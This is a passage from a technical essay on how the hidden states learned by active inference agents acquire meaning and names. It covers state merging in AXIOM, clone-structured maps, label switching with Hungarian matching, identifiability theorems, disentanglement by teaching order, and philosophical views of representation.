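| (180, 20) and (160, 40) | −170.68 | −172.19 | Separation wins by 1.51 nats |

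In the middle row, one state usually has wings and the other usually has gills. A single column would have to give wings and gills each a probability close to one half, so the data are about 65 times as probable if the states stay separate.

The last row has the same proportions as the first but 20 times as many sightings. A difference between 10% and 20% gills could easily be chance after ten sightings of each state, but it is harder to dismiss after 200. A program that merged the states early couldn't simply undo the merge when the difference became clear, because it would have pooled their counts and kept no record of which sightings belonged to which state.

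This calculation is a special case of the general formula in which a simpler prior forces the two columns to be identical. Its only inputs are the counts. Like the free energy formula, it doesn't use the states' names or the reasons for telling them apart. If one column stood for a protected bird and the other for a pest, the counts in the first row would still favor merging them by 0.82 nats. To keep them separate, a designer would have to give the agent an observation that differs between the two birds or change the prior to favor separate columns.

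### Merging situations during play

AXIOM, the agent that learns video games from pixels, merges states while it plays. It does this only in its recurrent mixture model, whose components stand for typical situations. As *AXIOM* describes it, the program runs the following procedure every 500 frames:

1. It uses its current model to generate a set of imagined situations.
2. It selects up to 2,000 pairs of components, favoring pairs in which each component predicts the other's data well.
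3. It tries merging a pair by adding together what the two components have learned. Both totals include the same starting values, so it subtracts those values once.
4. It checks how well the merged model predicts the next reward and the object's next motion in the imagined situations. If the score is at least as good as before, it keeps the merge. Otherwise it undoes the merge and tries the next pair.

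Merging lets the agent generalize from single events. Each time a ball hits the bottom of the screen, the agent may create a component for a penalty at that spot. Merging several of these gives one component that predicts a penalty anywhere along the bottom. The merged component is also easier to name, because "missed the ball" describes it better than it describes a component that covers one spot.

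The researchers tested the value of merging by switching it off and comparing average rewards over ten runs. Without merging, the average fell from 190 to 45 in the game Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. It also fell in Bounce, Drive, Explode and Fruits. It rose in the other four games, but the rises in Aviate and Impact were small compared with the variation between runs.

Removing merging helped most in Cross, a game about crossing a busy road, where the average rose from −68 to −34. *AXIOM* attributes this to exploration, because merging components early reduces how much the agent expects to learn from new situations, so it explores less. Another published result fits poorly with this explanation. When the researchers kept merging but removed the agent's incentive to seek information, its average in Cross rose to −7.

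Because the test scores only the next reward and the next motion, it can allow merges between situations that a person would keep apart. In a game where coins and gems are both worth one point and both disappear when the player touches them, the program might have one component for touching a coin and another for touching a gem. Both predict the same reward and motion, so merging them leaves the score unchanged, and the rule accepts such merges. The similarity check in step 2 makes this pair less likely to come up, because the components involve different types of object, but doesn't rule it out.

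The program would still have separate object types for coins and gems, since this procedure doesn't merge types, but the merged component would cover touching either of them. An accurate name for it would be "touching something worth a point" rather than "touching a coin", even if the second name had fitted one of the original components.

The number of components in use fell sharply as the agent trained on Explode. According to *AXIOM*, this simplification reveals the minimal set of dynamics needed for optimal performance and makes the agent's decisions transparent. A shorter list of components is easier to inspect, but the results for Cross show that the simplified model doesn't always perform best. The surviving components are those that help to predict reward and motion, so someone inspecting the list can't assume that two things share a component because they are alike in other ways.

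## What gives a newly created state its meaning

A state that survives merging and pruning helps the agent predict something, but we can't tell from that alone what the state stands for. To find out, we can look at its likelihood column, its transitions, and how inferring it changes the agent's choice of actions.

A state's likelihoods and transitions can be read directly from the agent's arrays, but no array stores the state's effect on the agent's actions. That effect depends on the agent's preferences as well as on those arrays, so changing the preferences can change what the state leads the agent to do even if its likelihoods and transitions stay the same.

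The observations a state predicts, the outcomes it leads to, and the way it makes the agent act often point to the same name. A state for a hot stove, for example, predicts a red glow, leads to a burn if the agent touches the stove, and makes the agent keep its distance. A state is harder to name when one or two of the three don't help.

### Same observations, different futures

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model for surroundings in which different places look alike. The model gives each observation several hidden states, called clones. Every clone of an observation predicts that observation with certainty, so the clones have identical likelihood columns and differ only in their transitions.

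Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments*, built such a model into an active inference agent. One of their mazes has many red and white tiles and a single green one at the center, and the agent observes only the tile it is standing on. The researchers gave the model 40 clones per color and trained it on 10,000 steps. Starting from random transitions, the program uses the observations before and after each step to estimate which clone the agent was in, recalculates the transitions from those estimates, and repeats. It then keeps only the clones on the most probable path. Because the initial transitions are random, nothing determines in advance which clone will stand for which white tile.

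A later study shows why an agent might need clones of a goal as well as of a place. Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding*, simulated an agent that collects rewards in a maze in the repeating order A, B, C, B. Both B rewards are in the same place, and from there the agent has to go to C if it came from A, and to A if it came from C. Agents with two clones per goal came close to the best possible reward over 40 arrangements of the goals, while agents without clones confused the two visits and did much worse. *Bridging Cognitive Maps* (2023) had already used clones for a similar alternation task in a W-shaped maze.

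The two B states are a problem for any program that merges states by comparing likelihood columns. We can repeat the previous section's merging calculation for them. Suppose the agent has visited each B state ten times and made the same one of two possible observations on every visit. It always went from the first B state to C and from the second to A. Every count starts at 1.

| What the program compares | Log evidence, separate | Log evidence, pooled | Result |
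|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | −4.80 | −3.04 | Merging wins by 1.75 nats |
| Next goals only | −4.80 | −15.17 | Separation wins by 10.38 nats |
| Both | −9.59 | −18.22 | Separation wins by 8.62 nats |

A program that checked only the observations would merge the two states, and the agent would then have to guess where to go next. Someone who named the states from their likelihood columns would call both "B", so an accurate name has to mention the transitions, as in "at B, on the way to C".

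Transitions don't always determine what a state means, either. In the simpler version of the task, the four goals A, B, C and D are all in different places, and the upper level of the model is a cycle of four states. The cycle looks the same from every state, so the transitions can't make one state A and another C. The agent links the cycle to the maze through a separate table, the grounding likelihood, which records where each goal currently is. It learns this table again for each arrangement of the goals, and a cycle learned on the first arrangement worked for the other 39. "The upper-left goal" might therefore be a correct name for a state in one arrangement and wrong in the next. "A" is a safer name, but it only means the goal that the researchers listed first.

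*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) measured how closely clones match the places a person would name, using a related model outside active inference. Each square of a grid showed a handwritten digit, and several squares shared the same digit. After training, the researchers assigned each clone to the square where the model had most often inferred it. In the four test environments, between 95% and 100% of inferences, weighted by visits, fell on the assigned square.

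That is a close match, though the measure favors models with many clones, because a clone inferred only once always scores 100%. A typical square had 1.5 to 1.7 clones. When two clones share a square, naming both after the square leaves out whatever distinguishes them, which may be a real difference in context or just a leftover from training.

### States for whatever is left over

The meaning of an unused slot is harder to read from its likelihood column. In the animal agent, "none of the animals learned so far" is a much better name for such a slot than "random animal", because the agent uses the slot only when its other columns explain an observation badly. The slot's flat column, taken alone, describes an animal whose features are completely random, and no such animal exists in the simulation.

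The slot's name, "none of the above", depends on the other columns. If the agent learns about sturgeons in a different column, the slot no longer covers sturgeons, even though its own numbers haven't changed. Its transitions don't help identify it either, because in this simulation every animal stays the same animal until the trial ends. Once the agent starts using the slot for something new, the name is no longer true of it.

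Van de Maele and colleagues added a different kind of leftover state to their 2023 agent. The standard active inference model requires every action to lead somewhere, but a clone graph has no transition for an action that is impossible in a given state. Every impossible action therefore leads to a single extra state, which leads only to itself. This state predicts an observation that never occurs in the maze and that the agent strongly prefers to avoid.

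The agent is never in this state, so nobody could check its likelihood column against experience. The state is there to stop the agent from choosing impossible actions. Its meaning comes from its transitions and its role in choosing actions, and "impossible move" is a fair name. The designers knew this because they added the state for that purpose, but a person who found a similar state in a learned model would have to work out its meaning from the agent's plans.

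### Unlabelled slots on a changing beam

The beam agent that had four of its load positions deleted also has a state factor for whether the beam is clamped at the left end, the right end or both. The states of this factor are unlabelled context slots. Torzoni and colleagues write that hidden states "acquire semantic meaning" through their relationships with observations, actions and outcomes.

1. Before the agent starts work, the program tries 1,000 random actions under varying conditions and records three noisy sensors on the beam.
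2. It feeds each recording through a reservoir, a network of 400 artificial neurons whose connections never change, and sorts the results into clusters. There are as many clusters as context slots.
3. Once the agent is running, each new recording gives it two observations. One is the cluster that the recording belongs to. The other is how much the beam bends, on a scale from 1 to 6.
4. The agent infers the context slot, updates its counts and chooses where to put the load next.

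The program sets the bending scale separately for each cluster, so a 6 means a lot of bending compared with other recordings in that cluster rather than a fixed amount. Torzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the measure subjective.

All the slots start with nearly flat likelihood columns. As the counts build up, a slot begins to predict particular clusters and a particular amount of bending for each load position. For instance, a slot for the left-clamped beam should predict the most bending when the load is near the free right end.

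The transitions don't help distinguish the slots, because the model gives every slot a 90% chance of continuing and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the others, and the agent doesn't learn these numbers. Actions matter because the likelihood has a separate entry for each load position. The "outcome" is the bending, which is one of the two observations. So the likelihood contains all three relationships that Torzoni and colleagues mention. Part of a slot's meaning also comes from the clusters that the program divided the recordings into before the agent learned anything.

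Over 100 simulation runs with different random seeds, the agent's beliefs about the supports became more consistent with the true supports over time. By the end it scored about 15% higher on bending than an agent that learned but didn't seek information. In another test, the agent had five slots for the three support conditions. Slots that regularly explained a recurring pattern became specialized, and the others stayed nearly flat. This agent was about as accurate as the three-slot agent, and the result also held when the sensors measured strain instead of displacement.

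To score the agent's beliefs, however, the researchers first had to decide which slot stood for which support. They did this after each run. For every time step they took the most probable slot, then counted how often each slot coincided with each true support. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists, found the pairing with the greatest overlap. An invented run of 60 steps shows what this does:

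| Most probable slot | Clamped left | Clamped at both ends | Clamped right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Slot 2 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

If someone named the slots in the order of the columns, the agent would be right on 6 of the 60 steps. With the same beliefs, it is right on 50 under the best pairing, in which slot 1 is "clamped right", slot 2 is "clamped left" and slot 3 is "clamped at both ends".

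The matching therefore supplies the names. It uses the true supports, which the agent never observes, and picks the names that best fit the same run that the researchers then score. Three slots allow only six pairings, so choosing the best one can't turn useless beliefs into accurate ones. If the agent always gave each slot a probability of one third, its score would be equally poor under every pairing. The good scores show that the slots carry information about the supports, but not that anyone could have named the slots without already knowing the supports.

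Torzoni and colleagues redid the matching for every seed, because slot 1 might stand for the left clamp in one run and the right clamp in the next. Before scoring, they added up the probabilities of any slots that belonged to the same support. They don't explain how they assigned the two extra slots in the five-slot test to supports, although a one-to-one pairing would leave those slots unmatched.

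Writing "clamped left" next to slot 2 in the code would change none of the agent's predictions or actions. McDermott makes this point about wishful mnemonics in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). The beam researchers avoid such mnemonics by naming the slots only after the run and checking the names against the true supports.

### One state for two categories

A state can also cover two things that people would name separately, because the agent responds to both in the same way. Ordinary learning isn't designed to group things by response. Hawks and parrots shared a column because it fitted both, whether or not they call for the same response. The response matters only if the designers include it in the comparison. *AXIOM*'s merging test comes close to this by scoring rewards, so it could merge touching a coin with touching a gem.

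A second experiment by Torzoni and colleagues shows that two categories can require the same action and still be distinguishable. The agent controls a frame made of two columns and a crossbeam, and tries to reduce vibration without using more stiffness than it needs. The loads that shake the frame come from the left, the right or above. The agent stiffened the columns and kept the crossbeam flexible against horizontal loads, and did the opposite against vertical loads, so loads from the left and right require much the same response.

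Separate states for left and right can help a model predict vibration, because the sensors can register a different pattern for each. There would be little reason to have both states if a state's meaning were only its role in action. Over 50 runs, the agent's beliefs about the load were nearly as accurate as those of the best comparison agent, which explored at random. The published score averages over all three loads, so it doesn't show how often the agent confused left with right.

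If an agent did use one state for loads from the left and from the right, "sideways load" would be an accurate name and "load from the left" would not. Whether the state is too coarse depends on the job. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, makes this point about maps. An architect planning a housing estate needs a more detailed map than a tourist, and the extra detail would get in the tourist's way. One state for sideways loads is enough to choose the stiffness of the columns, but an engineer looking for damage on one side of the frame would need two.

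### Whether a state is really about anything

Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact it is that a state stands for a hawk or a left clamp. Most of this debate is about brains and predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. The debate also applies to artificial agents because they use the same kind of generative model.

On one view, a model represents the world by sharing its structure, as a map does. Gładziejewski describes three respects in which a generative model can resemble its surroundings: how likely each cause is to produce each sensation (the array A), how the causes affect one another over time (B), and how common each cause is (D). Resemblance alone isn't enough, since a key matches its lock without representing it. The model also has to guide action, work partly independently of what is in front of the agent, and let the agent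 detect errors when its actions fail.

An agent's actions can fail because its likelihood column for hawks is wrong, or because the column is right but the agent infers "hawk" when it is looking at a parrot. The failure doesn't show which of these happened. A misnamed state is a different kind of error. The agent doesn't use the names, so a wrong name won't make its actions fail, but it can mislead people who rely on it.

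Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, develop the structural view further by arguing that a part of a model has content only through its place in the whole. This fits the spare slot well. They also propose measuring misrepresentation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's approximate beliefs and the exact beliefs that its own model implies. In the earlier example with hawks and sturgeons, suppose the agent's model implies a probability of 0.9 for the hawk after the agent sees wings. If the agent stays at fifty-fifty, the divergence is 0.51 nats. A second measure compares the model with the actual probabilities in the world. Neither calculation includes the names, so an agent could score perfectly on both even if all its states were misnamed.

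On the structural view, a name can still be right or wrong. If a column named "Parrot" matches large birds in general, the name is wrong even if nobody ever notices.

Other philosophers doubt that the theory supports this much. Facchin (2021), in *Are generative models structural representations?*, argues that the structural reading currently lacks adequate justification. *Moderate Predictive Processing* argues that the framework constrains the content of generative models too weakly to settle the dispute, and calls for more modest claims. Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. The hawk column's mathematical content would be a probability distribution over features, and its cognitive content would be that it is about hawks.

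An instrumentalist goes further and treats hidden states as part of the modeler's description. Mel Andrews, and Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, have criticized active inference researchers for moving too easily from the mathematics of a model to claims about the system it describes. When the system is a brain, the hidden states may not exist in it at all. The question is easier for an artificial agent, because the columns are in the computer's memory and the program uses them to choose actions. It is still an open question whether a column is about hawks in itself or only because people find it useful to describe it that way.

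For an instrumentalist, to misname a state is to describe it poorly. "Parrot" is a bad name for the large-bird column because it leads people to expect color preferences that the column doesn't have, and "large bird" is better because it leads to fewer wrong expectations. No further fact makes a name right or wrong, and two people with different purposes could use different names for the same state without either being mistaken.

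In most cases the two views would reject the same names, but they differ when two names fit everything the agent has encountered. Suppose the beam is always held by clamps, and the agent infers slot 2 when the left end is fixed. "Clamped left" and "fixed at the left end" then lead to the same expectations, and an instrumentalist can use whichever is more convenient. On the structural view, one of them may describe the state better, and bolting the left end instead of clamping it could help show which. If the bolted beam moves the same way, the sensors will give the same readings and the agent will infer slot 2 again, so "clamped left" was too narrow.

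## Why the same data can yield different states

Two different sets of hidden states can explain the same observations equally well. An agent could learn either set, and names that fit one may not fit the other. If the sets differ only in how the states are numbered, the mismatch is easy to correct. It is harder to correct if they divide the world into different factors or contain different numbers of states.

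### The same states in a different order

If we swap the hawk and sturgeon columns in the animal agent's likelihood table, their entries in the initial-state prior, D, and their rows and columns in the transitions, B, the agent will predict exactly what it did before. The preferences, C, stay the same because they score observations. The two versions have the same evidence, as long as the starting counts treat all the states alike. Eight states can be numbered in 8! = 40,320 ways, and no amount of data can favor one over another.

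This is why the learned animals were often in different columns from the intended ones. Smith and colleagues expected this because nobody told the agent which animal it was seeing.

This affects what the agent's accuracy scores mean. The agent reports an animal by choosing a word, and its model ties each word to a column. If it learns parakeets in the minnow column and minnows in the parakeet column, it will call each by the other's name. Strict marking would give it at most 75%, because two of the eight animals would always be wrong. But the published average for learning these two animals was 98.75% over eight runs, so no run can have scored as low as 75%.

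Strict marking would be even harsher on an agent that started with eight blank columns. If the agent learned all eight animals perfectly but assigned them to columns at random, on average one would land in its intended column, for a score of about 12.5%. The published average was 81.21%, so the scoring almost certainly gave credit for animals in other columns, though the main text doesn't describe how. If so, the scores show how well the agent told the animals apart, and someone else matched its columns to the right names.

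Statisticians call a related problem label switching. Papastamoulis (2015) explains in *label.switching* how it arises when researchers fit mixture models and hidden Markov models by random sampling. The sampler produces many draws, each a plausible set of parameters. If the prior treats K states alike, every good solution has K! versions that differ only in how the states are numbered, and a sampler that explores properly will move among them. Averaging the draws can then be meaningless. Suppose state 1 gives wings a probability of 0.9 in half the draws and 0.1 in the other half, while state 2 does the reverse, because the two have swapped numbers. Both states then average 0.5, which describes neither.

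An active inference agent usually keeps one set of counts, so it settles on one numbering of its hidden states. Another run can number the same states differently, which causes problems when someone averages several runs or copies the names from one run to another.

Some results don't depend on how the states are numbered, such as the probability of seeing wings next or whether the agent assigned two sightings to the same state. *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues, 2015) points out that relabelling is unnecessary for such results. A list of names does depend on the numbering, so it needs relabelling.

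The simplest way to relabel states is to sort them, for instance by their probability of wings. Papastamoulis notes that this rarely works because one parameter seldom separates all the states. Here it would separate birds from fish but leave the four birds in an arbitrary order. A method that Stephens published in 2000 compares how the draws classify the observations:

1. For each draw, list the probability that each observation belongs to each state.
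2. Average these lists over all the draws, using the current numbering.
3. Renumber the states in each draw to bring its list as close as possible to the average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the match stops improving.

Trying every numbering in step 3 would be slow, since 20 states have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. The program can instead give each pair of states a mismatch score and use the Hungarian algorithm to efficiently find the one-to-one matching with the lowest total. The beam researchers used this algorithm to match context slots to supports.

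In an invented example, someone has named three states from one run. Their probabilities for big, gray and wings are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) for the hawk, (0.9, 0.1, 0.9) for the parrot and (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) for the sturgeon. A second run produces three unnamed states. When a named state is paired with an unnamed one, their mismatch is the sum of the differences between their probabilities.

| Second run | Big, gray, wings | Cost as hawk | Cost as parrot | Cost as sturgeon |
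|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| State 3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The best matching makes state 1 the sturgeon, state 2 the hawk and state 3 the parrot, with a total mismatch of 0.9. The next best has a total of 1.3. But state 3 is closer to the hawk than to the parrot, and it predicts a bird that is more often gray than colorful. It gets the name "parrot" only because state 2 fits "hawk" better. One-to-one matching assigns every name whether or not it fits, so anyone who relies on it should set a maximum mismatch and leave any state that exceeds it unnamed.

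### The same states in different factors

Suppose there are four equally common animals, and a model describes them with two factors of two states each. Size and color are the obvious factors, but a third property could replace either of them. An animal has this property, which we can call "match", if it is large and gray or small and colorful.

| Animal | Size | Color | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
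| Large gray | Large | Gray | Yes |
| Large colorful | Large | Colorful | No |
| Small gray | Small | Gray | No |
| Small colorful | Small | Colorful | Yes |

Any two of the three properties identify the animal. The four animals therefore fit a two-by-two grid in three ways: by size and color, size and match, or color and match. "Match" sounds contrived because we defined it from size and color. Someone who started with size and match would have to define gray just as awkwardly, as the color of large animals that match and small animals that don't.

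If the likelihood has a separate column for every combination of states, we can't use the observations to choose between these grids. The column for "large and gray" in the first grid becomes the column for "large and matching" in the second, with the same numbers. The other three columns carry over in the same way, so all the predictions stay the same. More data won't help, because models that always make the same predictions gain the same evidence.

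We can break the tie by preferring models in which each observation depends on few factors. Suppose the agent observes size and color separately, and its model can ignore a factor that doesn't affect an observation. The color observation then needs two likelihood columns in the size-and-color grid, one for each color, but four in the size-and-match grid, because there neither factor alone determines the color.

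After ten error-free sightings of each animal, with every count starting at 1, the two columns have a combined evidence of 1/21 × 1/21, or 1/441. The four columns have (1/11)⁴, or 1/14,641. The size-and-color grid therefore has the higher log evidence, by 3.50 nats. Its lead over the color-and-match grid is the same, because there the size observation depends on both factors. But the result depends on which sensors people gave the agent. If it had one sensor for size and another for match, the size-and-match grid would have the highest evidence.

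Changes over time can also break the tie if the model assumes that its factors change independently. Suppose an animal's size and color each have a 10% chance of switching at every step. The match switches when exactly one of them does, so when the size switches, the match usually does too. A model that treats size and match as independent can't represent this link. On average it loses about 0.146 nats per step, or 14.6 nats over 100 steps.

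This works only if both size and color change. If the color never changed, the match would switch exactly when the size did, and a color-and-match grid would fit as well as a size-and-color grid. We could then call the changing factor either "size" or "match", with no way to tell from the data which was right.

### What identifiability theorems guarantee

A model is identifiable if its observations are enough to determine its parameters. Theorems about identifiability assume that we know the exact probability of every possible observation, which separates this question from the problem of limited data. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) proves results for several kinds of model, including the latent-class model. In that model, a single hidden variable determines the probabilities of several features, and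 the features are independent once we know its state. The animal agent's likelihood has this form.

Their results show that the observations determine the parameters only up to renumbering the classes, so a model with r classes has r! equivalent versions. The results are also "generic", meaning that exceptions exist but parameters chosen at random have zero probability of being one. The proofs use a theorem by Kruskal that needs three observed variables, or three groups of them, that are independent given the hidden state. With two-valued features, the number of features that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

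The animal agent has too few features for this guarantee to apply to single sightings. Three two-valued features have eight combinations, whose probabilities must add up to one, so only seven of those probabilities are independent. A model with eight classes has 31 unknowns: 24 feature probabilities and seven independent class frequencies.

Each of the eight animals has a different combination of features, and all are equally common, so each combination appears one eighth of the time. A single state that gives every feature value a probability of one half predicts the same frequencies. An agent that saw each animal only once couldn't tell from these frequencies that there was more than one kind. A second look at the same animal would help, because a hawk stays big, gray and winged, while the single-state model predicts that its features will vary from one look to the next.

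Having at least as many independent numbers as unknown parameters doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman with three classes and four two-valued features. It has 14 unknown parameters and 15 independent numbers to determine them, yet infinitely many sets of parameters produce the same observations.

The theorems leave open two questions that matter for naming states. They take the number of classes as given. They also treat a combination of factors as one hidden variable, so the three grids count as different numberings of the same four classes. The theorems can therefore establish that there is a class for large gray animals, but not that "color" is one of the model's factors.

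Generic theorems also exclude some models that researchers build on purpose. For example, the clones that represent look-alike places in a maze have identical likelihood columns. Random parameters would almost never have this property, so a generic theorem doesn't show that the observations determine what each clone stands for.

### Teaching a program to separate shape from position

Machine-learning researchers call the recovery of separate factors disentanglement. *Supervised structure learning* uses a small example to test its method for growing a model. One of three shapes appears on a nine-by-nine grid of black or white pixels and can move one pixel at a time, vertically or horizontally. A shape that leaves one side of the grid reappears on the opposite side. The data also include a reward observation, which depends on whether the shape is near its own target location.

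The program receives pairs of successive observations and decides after each pair whether to expand its model. The researchers presented them in this order:

| Training images | Addition to the model |
|---|---|
| First shape at rest in each of the nine rows of the left-hand column | A factor with nine states |
| First shape moving up and down from those rows | Two moving paths for that factor |
| First shape at rest in the other columns of the top row | A second factor, with nine states |
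| First shape moving left and right along that row | Two moving paths for the second factor |
| Second and third shapes at rest in the top left corner | A third factor, with three states |

The finished model had the factors that a person would call vertical position, horizontal position and shape, but it was far from complete. The 9 × 9 × 3 states make 243 combinations, and the training images covered only 19 of them: one for each of the nine rows, eight for the remaining columns and two for the remaining shapes. None of them showed the first shape in the middle of the grid, or either of the other shapes outside the corner.

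The researchers then let the agent move the shapes itself. At first it mostly chose moves that would fill gaps in its likelihood table, and it visited every location within 128 trials. By about 300 trials, it was moving each shape to its target and leaving it there. It could do this because it already knew how the positions were connected and so could work out where a shape was from its own moves.

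The factors were separated largely because of the teaching order. A factor can't gain states once it has a movement, so after the first shape had moved up and down, the program had to start a new factor for a new column. If the program had first seen the shape at rest in all 81 locations, the same rule would have produced a single factor with 81 states. "Location" would be a good name for that factor, but the model would have no separate factor for vertical position.

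Other orders could produce less familiar factors. Suppose the researchers had first shown the shape at rest along a diagonal, moved it along that diagonal, and only then moved it sideways. The first factor would be diagonal position. Because the grid wraps around, nine diagonal positions and nine sideways shifts would still reach all 81 locations.

The order also determines what "top row" means for the other shapes. *Supervised structure learning* requires the teacher to introduce each new shape under the first state of every earlier factor, here the top left corner. The likelihood has a separate column for each combination, so it doesn't link the second shape's rows to the first shape's rows. If the second shape had first appeared in the center, the program would have treated the center as that shape's first row and first column. The movements would still work, but state 1 of the vertical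 factor would mean the top row for one shape and the middle row for another.

The researchers concede that the setup "may seem a little contrived" and call the learning supervised. Their software can generate the teaching sequence from a model that someone has already specified, and the program can then learn much the same model from the images. In that case, the names fit the learned factors because whoever specified the model already had those factors in mind. The researchers argue that much of the necessary order occurs naturally, since objects often stay still long enough to become familiar before they move. But they acknowledge that their examples need more order than this, such as showing every movement of one object before introducing the next.

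In the same paper, the program learned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving balls between three towers. A person might describe three balls with three factors, one for the position of each. The program learned a single factor with 60 states, one for each arrangement. The researchers attribute this to the physics of the puzzle, since a ball can't move if another is on top of it. But the teaching order would have led to a single factor anyway, because the program saw all the arrangements before it saw any moves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a different order would have given each ball its own factor.

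*Supervised structure learning* suggests that any form of disentanglement requires ordered data. The example with size and color casts doubt on this, because the preference for few dependencies selected a grid without using order. But that example relied on separate sensors for size and color, so people had supplied the structure in a different way.

### Different numbers of states

Two models of the same data can also have different numbers of states. Some states in the larger model then have no counterpart in the smaller one, so matching states between the models can't supply names for them.

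The same data can yield different states partly because some methods are built on the assumption that new states will keep appearing. One is the Dirichlet process mixture, which uses the Chinese restaurant process that AXIOM adapts. In this process, customers represent data points and tables represent states. After n customers, the next one starts a new table with probability α/(n + α), which never reaches zero. With α at 1, the expected number of tables is about 5 after 100 customers, 7.5 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000.

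If there are really three kinds of object, the data will be evidence against a large extra cluster, but much weaker evidence against one with only one or two members, so small extra clusters tend to persist. The statisticians Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison proved that, if α is fixed, the inferred number of clusters need not settle on the true number as the data grow. This can happen even when the model describes the shape of each cluster correctly.

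A finite mixture model with a prior on the number of components does better under ideal conditions. Nobile showed in 1994 that it settles on the true number if the form it assumes for the components is correct. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that when the assumed form is wrong, the probability of any particular finite number of components falls to zero as the data grow. For example, a model that assumes symmetrical clusters may need several components to cover one lopsided cluster. More data reveal smaller mismatches, which the model corrects by adding components.

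These proofs concern probabilities over all possible numbers of components. The programs in the previous sections choose one model at a time, and some limit its size, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. However, a wrong description is still a problem for these programs.

The animal agent assumes that an animal's features are independent once it knows the species. This is true in the simulation but may not be true of real birds. If a species has large, colorful males and small, gray females, it takes two columns to express the link between size and color, so the agent could gain evidence by splitting the species into two states. Someone who assumed that each state was a species would then give the males and females different species names.

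The splitting would eventually stop in this case, because three two-valued features have only eight combinations, and a model with eight states can reproduce any set of frequencies for them. Continuous measurements like AXIOM's colors and positions have no such natural limit, so the designers' limit on the number of components matters more.

An agent can create many states for something that people seldom count, such as styles of handwriting. *Supervised structure learning* gave a program 2,048 examples of each handwritten digit and let it create hidden states for the different styles. The researchers assumed that there were 128 styles and included this number in the program's prior. Once the program has found 64 styles, the prior probability that the next example has an old style equals the probability that it has a new one. Once the program has found 120, an old style is 15 times as likely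 as a new one under the prior.

Most digits had about 50 common styles, plus others that appeared only once or twice. For the digit 1, about 16 styles accounted for most examples. The model assumes that pixels vary independently within a style, but thickening or tilting a stroke changes many pixels together. Some of the 50 states may therefore represent the same style with a thicker or more slanted stroke. The researchers mention that a model could have separate factors for rotation and stroke width. Such a model might need far fewer styles, and "style" would then mean something different.

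### Narrowing the choice of models

With so many possible models, researchers usually consider only some of them. Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Natural building blocks for structured world models*, note that ten variables can form more than 10¹² different causal diagrams, even if we ignore the variables' labels. To make the search manageable, they propose fixing most of the architecture and searching over four settings, one of which controls the number of independent factors. But a program that chooses a model with two factors still has to determine whether they are size and color or size and match.

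Da Costa and colleagues also say that current methods can measure uncertainty about states and parameters, but not yet about structure. An agent might therefore report that it is 90% sure it is looking at a hawk, without indicating that a model with different states would fit the data almost as well.

In their 2025 work on artificial reasoning, Friston and colleagues narrow the choice with symmetries, meaning they require the states of one factor to line up with those of another. Their agent plays a game with three balls, each of which is red, green or blue. It can look at only one ball at a time and must choose a color. If the center ball is green, the correct answer is green. If the center ball is red, the answer is the color of the left ball, and if it is blue, the answer is the color of the right ball. The agent knows how everything works except this rule.

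There are 27 arrangements of the balls, four places to look (including a starting point) and four choices (including no choice), which makes 432 combinations. Each added requirement leaves fewer possible rules:

| Requirement | Possible rules |
|---|---|
| Each combination is either correct or incorrect | 2⁴³², or about 10¹³⁰ |
| Each arrangement has one correct pairing of choice and place to look | 16²⁷, or about 3 × 10³² |
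| The correct choice is the color of one of the balls | 3²⁷, or about 7.6 × 10¹² |
| The color of one particular ball determines which ball to copy | 81, including some duplicates |

The last two requirements use the names of the states. The program looks for factors that share "annotated" states, and it can link the choices to the balls because people labeled both sets red, green and blue. In the earlier examples, renaming the states did not affect what an agent learned. Here, labeling the choices A, B and C would prevent the program from generating the 81 rules. With only numbers, it would also have to consider six ways of pairing the three choices with the three colors, for a total of 486 rules. If someone mislabeled the states, the true rule might not be on the list.

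The agent counts what happens and uses Bayesian model reduction to score all the rules. It also chooses where to look and what to answer partly to tell the remaining rules apart. Over 64 games, it took an average of 19.4 trials to settle on a rule, compared with 28.5 when it didn't seek information about the rules or the likelihood. When it sought no information of any kind, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games.

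Choosing observations this way helps only if the competing models predict different results. If the likelihood and the way the states change can take any form, no experiment can distinguish the size-and-color grid from the size-and-match grid.

The agent commits to a rule when the log odds in its favor exceed 16 nats, or about 9 million to 1. In one of the 64 games, it committed to the wrong rule after only six trials. Friston and colleagues say that jumping to conclusions is always possible, even with a strict threshold. But if the odds were accurate, such mistakes would be extremely rare, so one mistake in 64 games suggests that the method can be overconfident even when the true rule is among the candidates.

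## How people attach names and how a name can be tested

A name for a learned state is a hypothesis. Writing "hawk" next to column 4 implies that the agent will infer state 4 when it sees a hawk, that it won't when it sees a parrot, and that the state predicts what hawks look like. Any of these can be false. Because the same data can support different sets of states, a name that was right for one trained agent has to be checked again for the next.

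### Where names come from

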